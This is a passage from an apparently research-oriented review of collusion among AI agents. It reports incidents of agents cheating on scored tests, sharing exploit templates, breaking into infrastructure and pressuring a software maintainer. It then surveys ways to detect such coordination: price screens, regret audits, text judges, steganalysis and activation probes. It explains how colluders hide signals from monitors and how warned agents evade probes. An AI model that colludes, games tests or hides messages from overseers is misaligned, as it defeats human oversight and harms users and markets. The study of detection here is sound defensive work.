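This rivalry makes the case hard to classify as collusion. The exploit spread through the library without any agreement, and an agent that copies a trick to beat the agent it copied from is competing. Agents that passed templates to one another, knowing what they were for, come closer to the definition, since they coordinated to break a rule and gain unearned credit. The published percentages do not separate the two groups. The share who colluded in this run is therefore at most the 14 per cent who cheated, and probably lower.

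One objector examined the library, warned three other agents that the proofs were fake, filed complaints and stopped work until somebody restored integrity. Another confirmed the flaw in a private test, declined to use it, posted a public warning, reported it to the organisers and quit. None of this stopped the cheating. The agents could not remove fake proofs or penalise cheats, and nobody monitored the complaints channel during the run, though the researchers read the complaints afterwards.

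In the simulated workplace chat of Kaushik and colleagues, by contrast, no ordinary agent reported a schemer in any trial. This is probably because the schemers exchanged hints inside ordinary conversation, whereas the fake proofs sat in a library that every agent could read. Paglieri and colleagues therefore argue for open channels with enforceable rules, and their argument is also a reason to be careful about isolating agents completely.

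Over 90 per cent of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, against 14 per cent at DeepMind, but the two figures are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The Hugging Face figure covers only agents that had already chosen to spend hours on a board devoted largely to cheating. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 12 per cent of the total. The DeepMind figure covers every agent, including the 62 that knew nothing about the coordination.

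### How often it happens

These cases show that agents can coordinate against their instructions outside experiments designed to elicit it. Researchers in earlier studies had offered agents a secret channel or told them to look for partners, but nobody did either with the OpenAI agents. DeepMind's agents did have communication channels, which were meant for honest work. tbreak reports that the same split between agents that cheated and agents that objected appeared in independent runs.

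These cases are a poor basis for estimating a rate. The 1,200 agents on the July board did not make 1,200 independent decisions to collude, because one agent's message drew in the others. Statistically, the board is closer to a single event. Every case also involved an automatically scored test, and two came from the same company, OpenAI. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case at another company, in which Anthropic's agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious software. But even a longer list of cases would not give a rate without a count of how often agents could have colluded.

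The list is also biased toward incidents that outsiders can detect. The public learned of one OpenAI board after the agents using it had attacked a company, and of the other because its users wrote on a public website. Outsiders could not have discovered a board that stayed on internal servers and only raised test scores. But the list may overstate how often deployed agents coordinate, because the agents in the July tests ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. That experiment was preliminary and measured break-ins, so it is weak evidence about whether deployed agents would exchange unauthorized messages.

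OpenAI is much better placed than outsiders to measure the rate of unauthorised coordination. It has searched the written reasoning from millions of past runs and says that agents learned to use improvised channels in rare cases. But it reports the trend in unauthorised communication for only one training run, and a search of written reasoning can miss agents that coordinated without writing about it.

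## Detecting collusion from prices and actions

Agents that coordinate without writing anything down still set prices, place bids and claim tasks, and investigators can search records of these actions for signs of collusion. Some methods use only data that an outsider can collect. Others require a seller's private logs or a working copy of its program, which an investigator can usually get only with legal powers or the seller's consent.

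| Method | What the investigator needs | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Variance screen | Market prices, ideally with costs | Prices that barely move |
| Structural-break screen | A long price history, ideally with costs | A sudden change in how prices follow costs |
| Correlation or mutual information | Each agent's actions over many rounds | Actions that depend on each other |
| Forced-deviation test | Working copies of the programs | Retaliation against a price cut |
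| Regret audit | One seller's prices, sales and pricing probabilities, and a range for its costs | A seller that keeps passing up profit |
| *Colosseum* | All agents' actions, the task's scoring rule and a list of suspects | A group that gains on its teammates or lowers the team's score |

### Prices that barely move

A variance screen divides the standard deviation of each market's prices by their average and flags the markets with the lowest ratios. The reasoning is that cartel members have to agree on every price change, so they often leave prices alone when costs move. In the Cournot market with two sellers, suppose the unit cost rises from 10 to 16. Competing sellers raise the price from 40 to 44. A cartel that recalculates the monopoly price raises its price from 55 to 58, and one that wants to avoid renegotiating keeps it at 55.

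This reasoning is weaker for software, which can easily adjust a collusive price every hour. Many of the Q-learners in the simulations by Calvano and colleagues settled into repeating price cycles, which a variance screen could miss.

Lee's experiment with language-model sellers offers a rough check of screening for steady prices, because he recorded how many runs had almost stopped changing price. A screen that flagged every combination of models in which most runs had settled would have picked out six of the eleven, including the four most profitable, but it would have missed all five that included GPT sellers, whose prices kept moving. Costs never changed in that market, so sellers that had learned to compete would also have held their prices steady. The screen is informative only when costs or demand change enough that competitive prices would change too.

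Investigators use a structural-break screen to look for the date when a cartel began or collapsed. They first fit one pricing rule, such as a fixed margin plus some multiple of cost, to the whole price history. Then they split the history at each possible date, fit separate rules before and after, and pick the date where the split improves the fit most. The best of several hundred dates will improve the fit somewhat by chance, so the improvement must be larger to count as evidence of a break than if the date had been chosen in advance.

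A price jump from 40 to 55 while the cost stays at 10 would be a clear break, but a rival leaving the market could also cause one. New software can also change how a petrol station sets prices without any collusion, and economists used such changes to identify the German stations that had probably adopted it. The method also needs a competitive period for comparison, and Lee's all-Claude markets had almost none because they converged on a single price within 10 to 15 periods of opening.

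### Prices that move together

Correlation between sellers' prices is an unreliable sign of collusion. Suppose a product costs two competing sellers 10, 14, 11 and 17 in four successive weeks. One always adds 3 and charges 13, 17, 14 and 20, while the other adds 5 and charges 15, 19, 16 and 22. The correlation between their prices is exactly 1, although neither has looked at the other's price, so a screen for high correlation would flag them. The same screen would miss two cartel members who both charge 25 every week, because correlation is undefined when prices don't vary.

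An investigator who knows the sellers' costs can remove their effect on prices and check whether the remaining variation is correlated, but sellers also respond to other shared information. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of hotels in a business district, which all know that demand is higher during the week. They argue that no reasonable definition of collusion can forbid correlated prices, since every seller should be responding to the same customers.

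Even when agents' prices or actions are correlated without an outside cause, the correlation may not reflect a strategy. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Banchio and Mantegazza attribute such correlation to spontaneous coupling between algorithms that experiment independently and never threaten each other.

Correlation also measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose one seller switches evenly between a low, a middle and a high price, and its partner charges a high price whenever the first charges the middle one and a low price otherwise. The correlation is zero, although the first price determines the second. Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, therefore use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about another's:

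mutual information = sum over all pairs of actions of p(a, b) × log₂[p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is how often the two actions occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. In rock paper scissors, two players who choose at random and independently have a mutual information of zero. If one always copies the other's move by secret arrangement, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If the copier follows the arrangement only half the time and otherwise plays at random, the mutual information falls to 0.33 bits.

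Bonjour and colleagues report that the method detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock paper scissors and also worked in poker. Rock paper scissors is an unusually favourable test, because good players have no innocent reason for their moves to depend on each other. Two shops that respond to the same wholesale price would have high mutual information even without colluding, and the cartel that always charges 25 would have none.

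Mutual information also needs a lot of data when agents have many possible actions, because independent agents show some dependence by chance in a short record. Over 1,000 rounds, chance adds about 0.003 bits when each agent has three possible moves and about 0.14 bits when each has fifteen possible prices. An investigator therefore has to compare the result with what independent agents would produce.

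### Why most flagged markets may be innocent

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose 1 per cent of 10,000 markets are collusive, and a screen flags 90 per cent of the collusive markets and 5 per cent of the competitive ones. It then flags 90 of the 100 collusive markets and 495 of the 9,900 competitive ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged markets are collusive.

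If 10 per cent of markets were collusive, 67 per cent of those that failed the screen would be collusive, but nobody knows the true share for markets run by AI agents. An authority can reduce false positives by requiring a market to fail two screens. If the second screen were as accurate as the first and their errors were unrelated, 77 per cent of the markets that failed both would be collusive. In practice, the errors will often have the same cause. For example, a long period of steady costs could make competitive sellers fail a variance screen and leave a break screen with little useful data.

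A flagged market is therefore a reason to ask for the sellers' programs or records, and not enough to justify a penalty.

### Cutting a price on purpose

An auditor with copies of the programs can repeat the test that Calvano and colleagues used, forcing one seller's program to cut its price. If the rival cuts its price in response and the first seller loses money overall, the programs appear to deter cheating.

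Prices can drop and recover after a cut even without any rule for punishing cheats, so the test needs controls like Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's, such as a forced price rise. When they forced a cut on sellers that had never met, its effect was too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. They could calculate the most profitable way to cheat against each rival because a Q-learner in that market recognises only 225 situations. A language model that reads the last twenty rounds of prices could face far too many situations for an exact calculation, so an auditor could test only a sample.

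An authority may also have only one of the programs and need a stand-in for the other. A collusive program could then appear not to collude, because frozen Q-learners coordinate poorly with an unfamiliar partner.

Hartline and colleagues object more broadly to testing pricing programs on simulated markets. A program may take in so much information that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and the program will encounter different ones in use. A seller could also hide collusive behaviour from the test, as Volkswagen hid its diesel emissions. Hartline and colleagues are equally doubtful about inspecting the code, because inspection is expensive, can expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network.

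The test will also not flag a program that never retaliates but charges a high price whatever its rival does, even though its customers may still pay too much.

### Auditing what a seller could have earned

A regret audit tests for collusion without determining why prices are high. Hartline and colleagues treat a seller as non-colluding if its prices are close to the most profitable response to the market it faces. They check this using records of the seller's pricing program in actual use, and do not need the program's code or a model of its competitors.

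For each price the seller charged, the auditor checks whether another price would have earned more in the same rounds, holding the rivals' prices fixed. *Calibrated regret* is the average gain per round from the best set of replacements, such as "charge 1.67 whenever you charged 2.08". In the earlier two-seller example of faulty demand estimates, where production is free, a cartel member charging 2.08 earns 2.60. If it had charged 1.67 while its rival's price stayed the same, it would have earned 2.78, so its regret is about 0.17 per round. At the competitive price of 1.56, no replacement helps and the regret is zero.

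A simpler measure, external regret, compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging the best single price in every round. Hartline and colleagues give an example of why this isn't enough. Each buyer values each of two products at a random number between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else 0.66, the same high price as Seller 2.

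Seller 1's average profit is 0.178 per buyer, compared with 0.177 for the best single price, so external regret does not reveal a problem. But if Seller 1 had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, it would have earned 0.191. Its profits from poorer buyers hid its failure to compete for richer ones, and calibrated regret measures the two separately.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang show in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) that external regret can fail to detect collusion even when no seller has private information. In their example market, one seller manipulates the other's learning algorithm, which is of a common type, into charging high prices for a substantial share of the rounds. Both sellers earn more than they would in competition, yet each seller's external regret shrinks towards zero.

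### Sales at prices the seller never charged

The auditor can't observe what a seller would have sold at another price in the same round, so the original audit estimates this from random variation in the seller's prices. If a program charges 1.67 with a probability of one in ten, the auditor counts each sale at that price ten times to estimate what the seller would have sold by charging 1.67 every time. The program therefore has to record the probability of every price and occasionally use each one. Hartline and colleagues show that any good pricing algorithm can be adapted to do this with little loss in performance.

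The audit also allows for statistical error. With enough data, a seller will very probably pass if its true regret is below a chosen threshold, and will very probably fail if its estimated regret is at least twice that threshold under every cost the auditor considers plausible. Sellers in between may pass or fail.

An audit that required sellers to try every price would fail some honest ones, such as a shop that charges 2.99 and never 3.00. For prices a seller has not used, the refined audit assumes the worst case that fits the data. If sales never rise when the price does, the shop would sell no more units at 3.00 than at 2.99. Charging 3.00 would have earned it at most one extra cent per unit, so avoiding that price hardly hurts its audit result.

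A seller that never changes its price gives the auditor no evidence about lower prices, so it will usually fail the audit under the pessimistic assumption. The audit therefore catches the fixed-price cartel that correlation misses, but it also flags an honest seller with a fixed price.

### High costs, fast rivals and honest mistakes

An auditor rarely knows a seller's exact cost, so both versions use whichever cost in a permitted range gives the seller the lowest regret. A cartel member can exploit this. In the market above, 2.08 would be the best response to a rival charging 2.08 if each unit cost 0.83 to produce. The seller's true cost is zero, but its estimated regret would fall to zero if the auditor allowed costs up to 0.83. If the auditor allowed costs only up to 0.20, the estimate would still be about 0.10.

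Hartline and colleagues found this problem with simulated Q-learning sellers. Estimated regret was high when the auditor used a narrow, accurate range of costs, and low when the range extended far above the true cost. They suggest that regulators investigate what costs are reasonable in the industry before relying on the result.

The audit covers much of the conduct that a search for agreements or punishment would miss. Two sellers that reach 2.08 because they misestimate demand have the same regret as a cartel, and so does a slower online seller that charges 2.08 because a faster rival matches every price. The slower seller is earning as much as it can given the matching, but the audit calculates regret with the rival's price held fixed. Hartline and colleagues accept this result because they regard prices that depend on a rival's later reaction as collusive.

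Smaller price increases can still pass. If the faster seller responds as profitably as it can, the slower one charges 1.63 instead of 1.56. The faster seller then has no regret and the slower one has about 0.004, which a practical threshold would probably allow.

A program that prices badly for innocent reasons will also fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues concede that such a seller may not be colluding, but consider it fair to require better pricing because suitable algorithms exist. A failed audit is therefore better grounds for ordering a firm to fix its software than for calling it a member of a cartel. Because the audit judges each seller separately, it still works when every seller in the market colludes, unlike a screen that relies on comparing suspects with honest competitors.

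### Measuring collusion inside a team

Agents that work as a team have no competitive price, but they may have a score they are supposed to maximise together. *Colosseum* uses tasks called distributed constraint optimisation problems, in which each agent controls some of the decisions, every decision has a limited set of options, and a formula gives the team's total score for any combination of choices. Researchers can therefore change one agent's choice and recalculate the score without rerunning the conversation.

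In one task, agents represent software engineers with different skills and available hours. They discuss who should do what, and then each claims at most one job. The team gains points for finished jobs, especially urgent ones, and loses points for effort and when two agents claim the same job. The other tasks involve scheduling meetings and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments.

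A group of agents can take the easiest work without lowering the team's total score, so the team's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best possible score, may not reveal the group. The researchers also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more credit it could have earned by changing only its own choice. *Coalition advantage* is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the suspected colluders. If two colluders could each have earned 1 more point and their teammates could each have earned 4 more, the advantage is 3.

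The hospital task shows why both measures are necessary. The researchers told some agents to favour their own group, either while keeping the team's score up or without regard to it. When the group included the agent that distributes supplies, its members did well and usually gained relative to the others, while the team's regret stayed at 0.04 to 0.09, the same as without collusion. When the group instead tried to damage the team and accepted harm to itself, the team's regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.30. Groups of only hospital departments had fewer useful actions and often failed to get what they wanted.

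### Adding a secret channel

To see whether agents would collude without being told to, the researchers gave two randomly chosen members of each team a private channel. They described the channel neutrally and did not mention collusion. They then compared each team with one that had the same task but no private channel.

With the channel, coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models, but at least that many would rise about a third of the time if increases and decreases were equally likely. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19. A model that graded the conversations gave higher collusion scores to those with the channel, so across the models the channel changed what the agents said without a detectable effect on what they did. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their combined reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of 19 models.

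The researchers also ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times instead of 10 and found an average increase in advantage of 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. This is weak evidence because they chose the model after it had shown a large effect. They acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. Two teammates who can send extra messages may divide the work better without meaning to disadvantage anyone.

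### Who can talk to whom

The shape of the communication network affected how well colluders could mislead their teammates. In the meeting task, the researchers had several agents repeat the same false claim about one victim, such as that the victim was away all week. They tested networks in which every agent could talk to every other, lines, networks with a central agent, and three kinds of random network. In most networks, belief in the claim rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents repeating it, but the team's score often fell much less.

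Agents lowered the score more when each spread a false claim about a different victim, although fewer teammates believed them. An investigator who looked only for a lower score could therefore miss false claims that teammates believed. Belief in the claims often stayed low when all agents were connected directly or through one central agent, probably because teammates could easily check claims with others. In a separate test, a secret channel also had less effect on fully connected teams.

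### Colluding on paper

Some agents agreed to collude but failed to do it. The researchers put two colluding Kimi K2 agents in a team of six on the software task. The pair made plans in their private channel but often chose actions that did not help them, even though better ones were available. They gained little even when they chose first, so their failure was not simply due to other agents taking the best jobs.

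Encouraging colluders to deceive and manipulate the others did not solve this, and gave them a smaller advantage than simply telling them to maximise their combined reward. In the worst cases, persuasion by claiming authority or offering to trade favours more than doubled the colluders' regret, because both colluders went after the same job.

An investigator who relied on actions alone would miss these failed attempts, which might succeed with a more capable model. *Colosseum* has more basic limits outside the laboratory, because its measures require a known scoring formula and a list of suspected colluders. If every agent joins the coalition, there are no outsiders to compare it with. A drop in the team's score would still be some evidence of collusion, but incompetence could also cause it.

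### Replaying a decision with different wording

Actions can also show whether an innocent-looking message contained a hidden instruction. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) gave two sellers in a simulated auction a shared code. The second seller was to keep its price if the first seller's message began with S and lower its price if the message began with L.

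To run the test, the researcher takes the prompt the partner received, rewords the message without changing its meaning, and gives both versions to fresh copies of the model several times. The researcher then compares how often each version leads the copies to lower, keep or raise their price or withdraw from the market. The score ranges from 0, if the wording makes no difference, to 1, if the two versions never lead to the same action. The researcher repeats the procedure with an outsider, a copy of the same model that has not received the private instructions or notes, and subtracts the outsider's score from the partner's.

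The difference was 0.59 when the sellers used only the code, and between −0.10 and −0.01 in the three conditions without a code. Each condition had ten short markets, all using DeepSeek V4 Flash, and the sellers that used the code had been given it. The test requires complete logs and access to the model, and it assumes that the colluders do not anticipate it. It cannot detect sellers that collude because they share a bonus or that hide a signal in their choice of topic.

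## Detecting collusion from messages and model internals

Prices can look collusive for innocent reasons, so an investigator would also want to know what the agents said to each other and what their models were computing as they interacted. Monitoring the messages requires a copy of the conversation, while monitoring a model's internal state requires access to the running model, which few outsiders have.

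### Judges that read the conversation

The easiest monitor to set up is a separate language model that reads the agents' conversation. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested two such judges on simulated committees of three to eight agents. The agents discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options, only one of which the evidence supported. In 1,000 of the discussions, some members had secret instructions to push the other option discreetly. Each judge answered whether each member was secretly coordinating, and the probability it gave to "yes" became that member's suspicion score.

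Researchers usually grade monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen collusive run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. Both judges reached 0.97 when they could see the vote, but only 0.67 when they had to decide before the vote and the test included failed attempts. Successful collusion is visible in the votes, so a rule that flagged any committee with a vote for the unsupported option reached 0.99 without using the discussion.

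AUROC also does not show how well a monitor performs when false alarms have to be rare. When the threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of non-colluding committees, the better judge caught 25 per cent of collusion attempts before the vote and the other caught 10 per cent.

In 57 per cent of attempts, none of the colluders argued for their option in public before the vote, although most of these attempts failed. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that used the option every member had supported in each round, and it caught only 5 per cent of attempts. They treat this as an upper limit on what the public record can reveal. It can't be a limit on text monitors in general, because the better judge caught five times as many, presumably from clues such as tone.

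Judges do worse when agents use a code. Rose and colleagues had two blackjack players agree privately on a code for signaling the card count through small talk at the table. Claude models judging the table talk could not tell collusive games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of this kind of code. When the examples came from a committee task instead, Claude Sonnet caught 11 of 20 collusive games.

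In the verification game, where agents accept each other's work without the required log, Rose and colleagues found at least one agent breaking the rule in 229 of 480 rounds, but a Claude judge found collusive reasoning in only 2. Mohsin and Rahman applied a simple word-based classifier to conversations released from the original study, and it reached an AUROC of 0.89. The results probably differ because the Claude judge assessed the agents' justifications and later reflections, while the classifier used the chat, where many pairs had openly agreed to waive the rule. A judge therefore needs the whole conversation, including the agents' planning.

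### One message or a long history

Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, studied how much a monitor can learn from messages that all look ordinary. A small language model read incident reports and sent another agent one of 16 routes for each incident. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact unrelated to routing, and the sender chose among ordinary versions of its message to encode this fact. A decoder recovered the fact in all 8,192 test rounds. Routing accuracy was 98.60 per cent, compared with 98.90 per cent for an honest sender.

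Monitors that looked for odd structure, character patterns or unlikely wording did no better than chance. A monitor that knew how the sender chose its messages reached an AUROC of 0.645 from a single message and 0.972 from 16 messages. An honest sender could have written any of the messages, so the only evidence is that some versions appear slightly more often than they would from an honest sender.

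Rose and colleagues describe a way to combine weak evidence of this kind while keeping the overall risk of a false alarm low. Suppose an honest agent uses a certain phrase in half of its messages and a leaking agent uses it in 60 per cent. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.2 when a message contains the phrase and by 0.8 when it does not. These multipliers are the ratios of the two agents' probabilities. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 100. An honest agent's score has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching 100, however long the monitor watches. A leaking agent's score reaches it after about 230 messages on average, or about 24 if the agent uses the phrase 80 per cent of the time and the multipliers are recalculated to match. In practice a monitor would rarely know these probabilities, and Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests of the method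 to future work.

A long message history helps a monitor only if the leak changes the messages' overall pattern. Suppose an honest sender chooses between two phrases by tossing a coin, while a leaking sender chooses according to the private fact. If the fact is true in a random half of the reports, both senders use each phrase half the time, and a monitor that sees only the messages cannot tell the two apart. Pandey and colleagues built a sender that works this way. The decoder still recovered the fact in 97.7 per cent of rounds, while the AUROC of the monitor with knowledge of the earlier sender's method fell to 0.540.

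They also prove that an audit of messages can settle the matter only if, for each task, the sender has no other private information or the task leaves it no choice of message. Few conversations between language models meet either condition. The experiment involved one leaking sender and a decoder that anyone could use. Two colluders who share a secret key could be even harder to detect.

### Statistical traces of a hidden channel

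On a shared marketplace, a monitor may see many agents' messages and actions without seeing inside any of their models. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for this setting. His example is a procurement platform where competing suppliers' agents secretly agree which of them will win each contract. The detector combines five kinds of evidence:

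| Evidence | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Mutual information across many runs | Messages that predict who will win |
| Shuffling agents' identities | A link between particular agents and outcomes that is too strong for chance |
| Word and phrase frequencies | Wording that differs from ordinary messages on the same task |
| Timing | Pauses or bursts of activity that carry a signal |
| Tool calls | An unusual order of calls, or unusual inputs to them |

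A classifier turns the five measurements into one score. Ghanem sets the threshold so that 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 runs known to be honest would exceed it. He has not yet measured how well the detector works and labels the numbers in his paper as placeholders, so there is no detection rate to compare with those of the other detectors. According to Ghanem, an earlier detector, Tailor's *Audit the Whisper* (2025), also works from transcripts alone, but its evaluation used agents without tools and colluders who could vary their code only within a fixed family.

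The shuffling test assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but a real supplier with lower costs will win more often without colluding. The detector would need to account for such differences, or it would flag the most efficient firm.

Ghanem's main theoretical point is that the more information colluding agents pass in each round, the further their behaviour has to depart from that of honest agents, which makes them easier to detect. He predicts a rate below which no detector of this type can do better than guessing. That is discouraging, because a cartel may need to pass very little information. Naming the winner among four suppliers takes two bits per contract, and suppliers that have agreed to take turns need to send nothing more until someone cheats. Colluders can also spread a message over many sessions, which Ghanem says current methods largely miss.

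### Probes

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier, on activations from agents they know to be colluding and agents they know to be honest. Training sets a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is high for colluders and low for honest agents. A new agent's suspicion score is the same weighted sum computed from its own activations.

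The monitor then has to combine the scores of several agents. Suppose four agents score 2.4, 2.0, 0.2 and −0.2. Rose and colleagues test five ways of combining them:

- *Peak Suspicion* takes the highest score, 2.4.
- *Deception Split* subtracts the average of the bottom two from the average of the top two, which gives 2.2. It assumes that there are exactly two colluders.
- The *Asymmetry Probe* feeds the average, the spread and the split of the scores into a second classifier.
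- *Sorted Concatenation* gives a classifier all four agents' activations, ordered from the most to the least suspicious agent.
- *Activation Alignment* ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are to one another.

They tested these methods on NARCBench, a three-part benchmark they built. Each part has two colluders in a group of four agents. They trained the probes on 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, then applied them without retraining to the blackjack game and to six new kinds of task, including code review, stock manipulation and news framing. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five methods.

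| Model | Committees (held-out fields) | Unfamiliar tasks | Blackjack code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

The best method for each model detected the blackjack code almost perfectly, though the transcript judges had failed to. But an operator has to choose a method before knowing which will work best. Deception Split, the best choice for Qwen on unfamiliar tasks, more often than not rated GPT-OSS's collusive blackjack games as less suspicious than its honest ones.

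Strict thresholds also lower detection rates on unfamiliar tasks. With Llama, the best method caught 38 per cent of collusive runs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate is uncertain because the benchmark has only 36 honest runs of these tasks and 20 honest blackjack games. Collusion on unfamiliar tasks was also harder to detect in larger groups. With two colluders among eight Qwen agents, the five methods scored between 0.45 and 0.64 on these tasks, although blackjack detection stayed near 1.

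The benchmark's colluders all had instructions to collude. When Rose and colleagues applied the committee-trained probes to the verification game, where nobody had told the agents to break the rule, Sorted Concatenation reached 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64. The other three methods performed at chance.

### Concepts that only two agents share

Training a probe requires labelled examples of collusion, which are unavailable for schemes nobody expected. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) therefore introduces a method that compares agents with one another. The method uses the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a model's activations at a middle layer affects its later output, averaged over many prompts. The lens turns activations into a list of words that the model is disposed to output at that point, whether or not it outputs them. Each word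 corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the J-space is the set of activations that a small number of these directions can describe.

The researchers first examined colluding agents in NARCBench's committees just before they replied. The word lists for DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents included words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 of 100 cases, compared with 33 cases when the same agents had honest instructions. The gap probably overstates how well these words identify colluders, because the researchers chose them from words that were unusually common in the same colluders' lists.

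The researchers have stronger evidence that the agents use such concepts when decoding a hidden message. In the blackjack game, they swapped the directions for "HOT" and "Negative" inside the receiving player's model. The player then read 57 per cent of negative counts as hot, up from 2 per cent before the swap. Swapping the directions for random pairs of words had no such effect.

J-PACT detects collusion by looking for concepts that two agents share with each other but not with the rest of the group. Suppose the concept "decode" makes up 0.09 of one agent's J-space description and 0.04 of another's. Their shared strength is the square root of 0.09 × 0.04, or 0.06. J-PACT then subtracts the average shared strength between these two agents and the outsiders to get the contrast. If the outsiders don't have the concept, the contrast is 0.06. If every pair shares it equally, as with the topic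 of the discussion, the contrast is zero. The pair's score is its average contrast over the concepts it shares in this way.

Without labels, J-PACT reached an AUROC of 0.92 on committees, averaged over four models, compared with 0.99 for trained probes. A pair's history mattered here too, since J-PACT scored only 0.78 after one round and 0.92 after three. It detected the blackjack code about as well as the probes did.

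On the unfamiliar tasks, J-PACT scored 0.52, about chance, while the probes scored 0.73. J-PACT assumes that honest agents have the same role, but in those tasks their roles differed. For example, two honest code reviewers share concepts that the programmer doesn't. The method also works only if the agents it compares run on the same model. In a group of four, it cannot tell a colluding pair from the other two agents, so an investigator has to examine both pairs.

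### What the probes had learned

A probe could score well on NARCBench by recognising the secret instruction to collude rather than collusion itself, because every colluder had that instruction and no honest agent did. It could also be responding to the topic of collusion. Mohsin and Rahman cite earlier work in which probes for lying also responded to honest text about deception, and an agent that investigates fraud might trigger a collusion probe for the same reason. Rose and colleagues checked for accidental differences by training a probe to distinguish two random halves of the honest agents, and it scored near chance. But neither half had a secret instruction, so the check can't rule out that the collusion probes recognised the instruction.

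Mohsin and Rahman reused the benchmark's committee scenarios and added agents that could expose such shortcuts. Some had a secret instruction and a private channel for honest coordination. Others got the colluders' instruction word for word, plus a note saying that they had decided not to go along, and refused in the private channel. The researchers identify three pitfalls:

- *Outcome leakage.* A monitor that sees the vote can detect collusion from the result. As a control, they scored every attempt before the vote, including the 588 of 1,000 that failed.
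- *Instruction presence.* A monitor may detect that an agent received the instruction, whether or not it obeyed. The controls were the refusers and a second test with the instruction removed.
- *The public-record ceiling.* A probe can look better than a text monitor simply because the colluders said little in public. The control was the classifier that knew every member's stated position.

The table gives the results before the vote for committees running on Qwen3-14B.

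| Monitor | Attempts caught at 1% false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 20% | 0.68 |
| Better language-model judge | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained as in NARCBench | 6% | 0.78 |
| Probe trained with refusers as negative examples | 86% | 0.99 |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% | 0.91 |

The NARCBench-style probe could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A detector modelled on another published method, AcMAS, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. An operator who shut down every flagged agent would also shut down agents that had refused to collude.

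Training the probe with refusers appears to solve the problem, but the refusers' prompts contained the extra note, so the probe could be detecting the instruction without the note rather than collusion. The researchers therefore ran the same messages through the model again with the instruction and the private messages removed. The probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. With two other models and a code-review task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. Part of the drop may have occurred because the probe wasn't trained on this kind of input. But that can't explain why the probe also flagged 59 per cent of committees whose colluders had the instruction and didn't act on it.

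Mohsin and Rahman isolated the decision to join by giving agents identical instructions and letting each choose. A probe trained to separate those who joined from those who refused kept an AUROC of 0.73 on the earlier test without the instruction, so activations contain some information about the decision. However, the probe caught only 45 per cent of attempts when used as an alarm, and more training examples did not help. If 1 per cent of committees colluded, about 31 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Its worst false alarms came from agents that coordinated honestly in private.

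The researchers also removed the instruction to collude and trained the goal into the model's weights instead. The probes still ranked these agents above honest ones, with AUROCs of 0.99 for the probe trained with refusers and 0.93 for the one trained on choices. However, the probes' old alarm thresholds no longer worked. The first probe flagged every collusive committee but also 21 to 28 per cent of honest ones, while the second flagged no honest committees but only 14 per cent of collusive ones. The probes may also have responded to some other trace of the training text.

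Neither J-PACT nor the blackjack results have been tested with these controls. In blackjack, the colluding players had private instructions that the honest players lacked. NARCBench has no pairs that share a harmless secret task, and J-PACT might flag such pairs too.

A probe that detects instructions can still be useful, because an operator would want to know if an outsider slipped a secret instruction into an agent's input, even if the agent refused to follow it. An operator who can read the prompt would find the instruction there, so the probe is valuable when the operator can't read the prompt or when the goal came from training.

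Agents that know about the monitor are harder to catch. One version of Mohsin and Rahman's probe-based alarm caught 87 per cent of collusion attempts when agents were unaware of it, 71 per cent when they had been warned and 55 per cent when the colluders were also told to evade it. Resetting the alarm's threshold reversed much of this decline. The agents had not been trained to beat the probe, and such training could make evasion more effective.

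### Who can run each monitor

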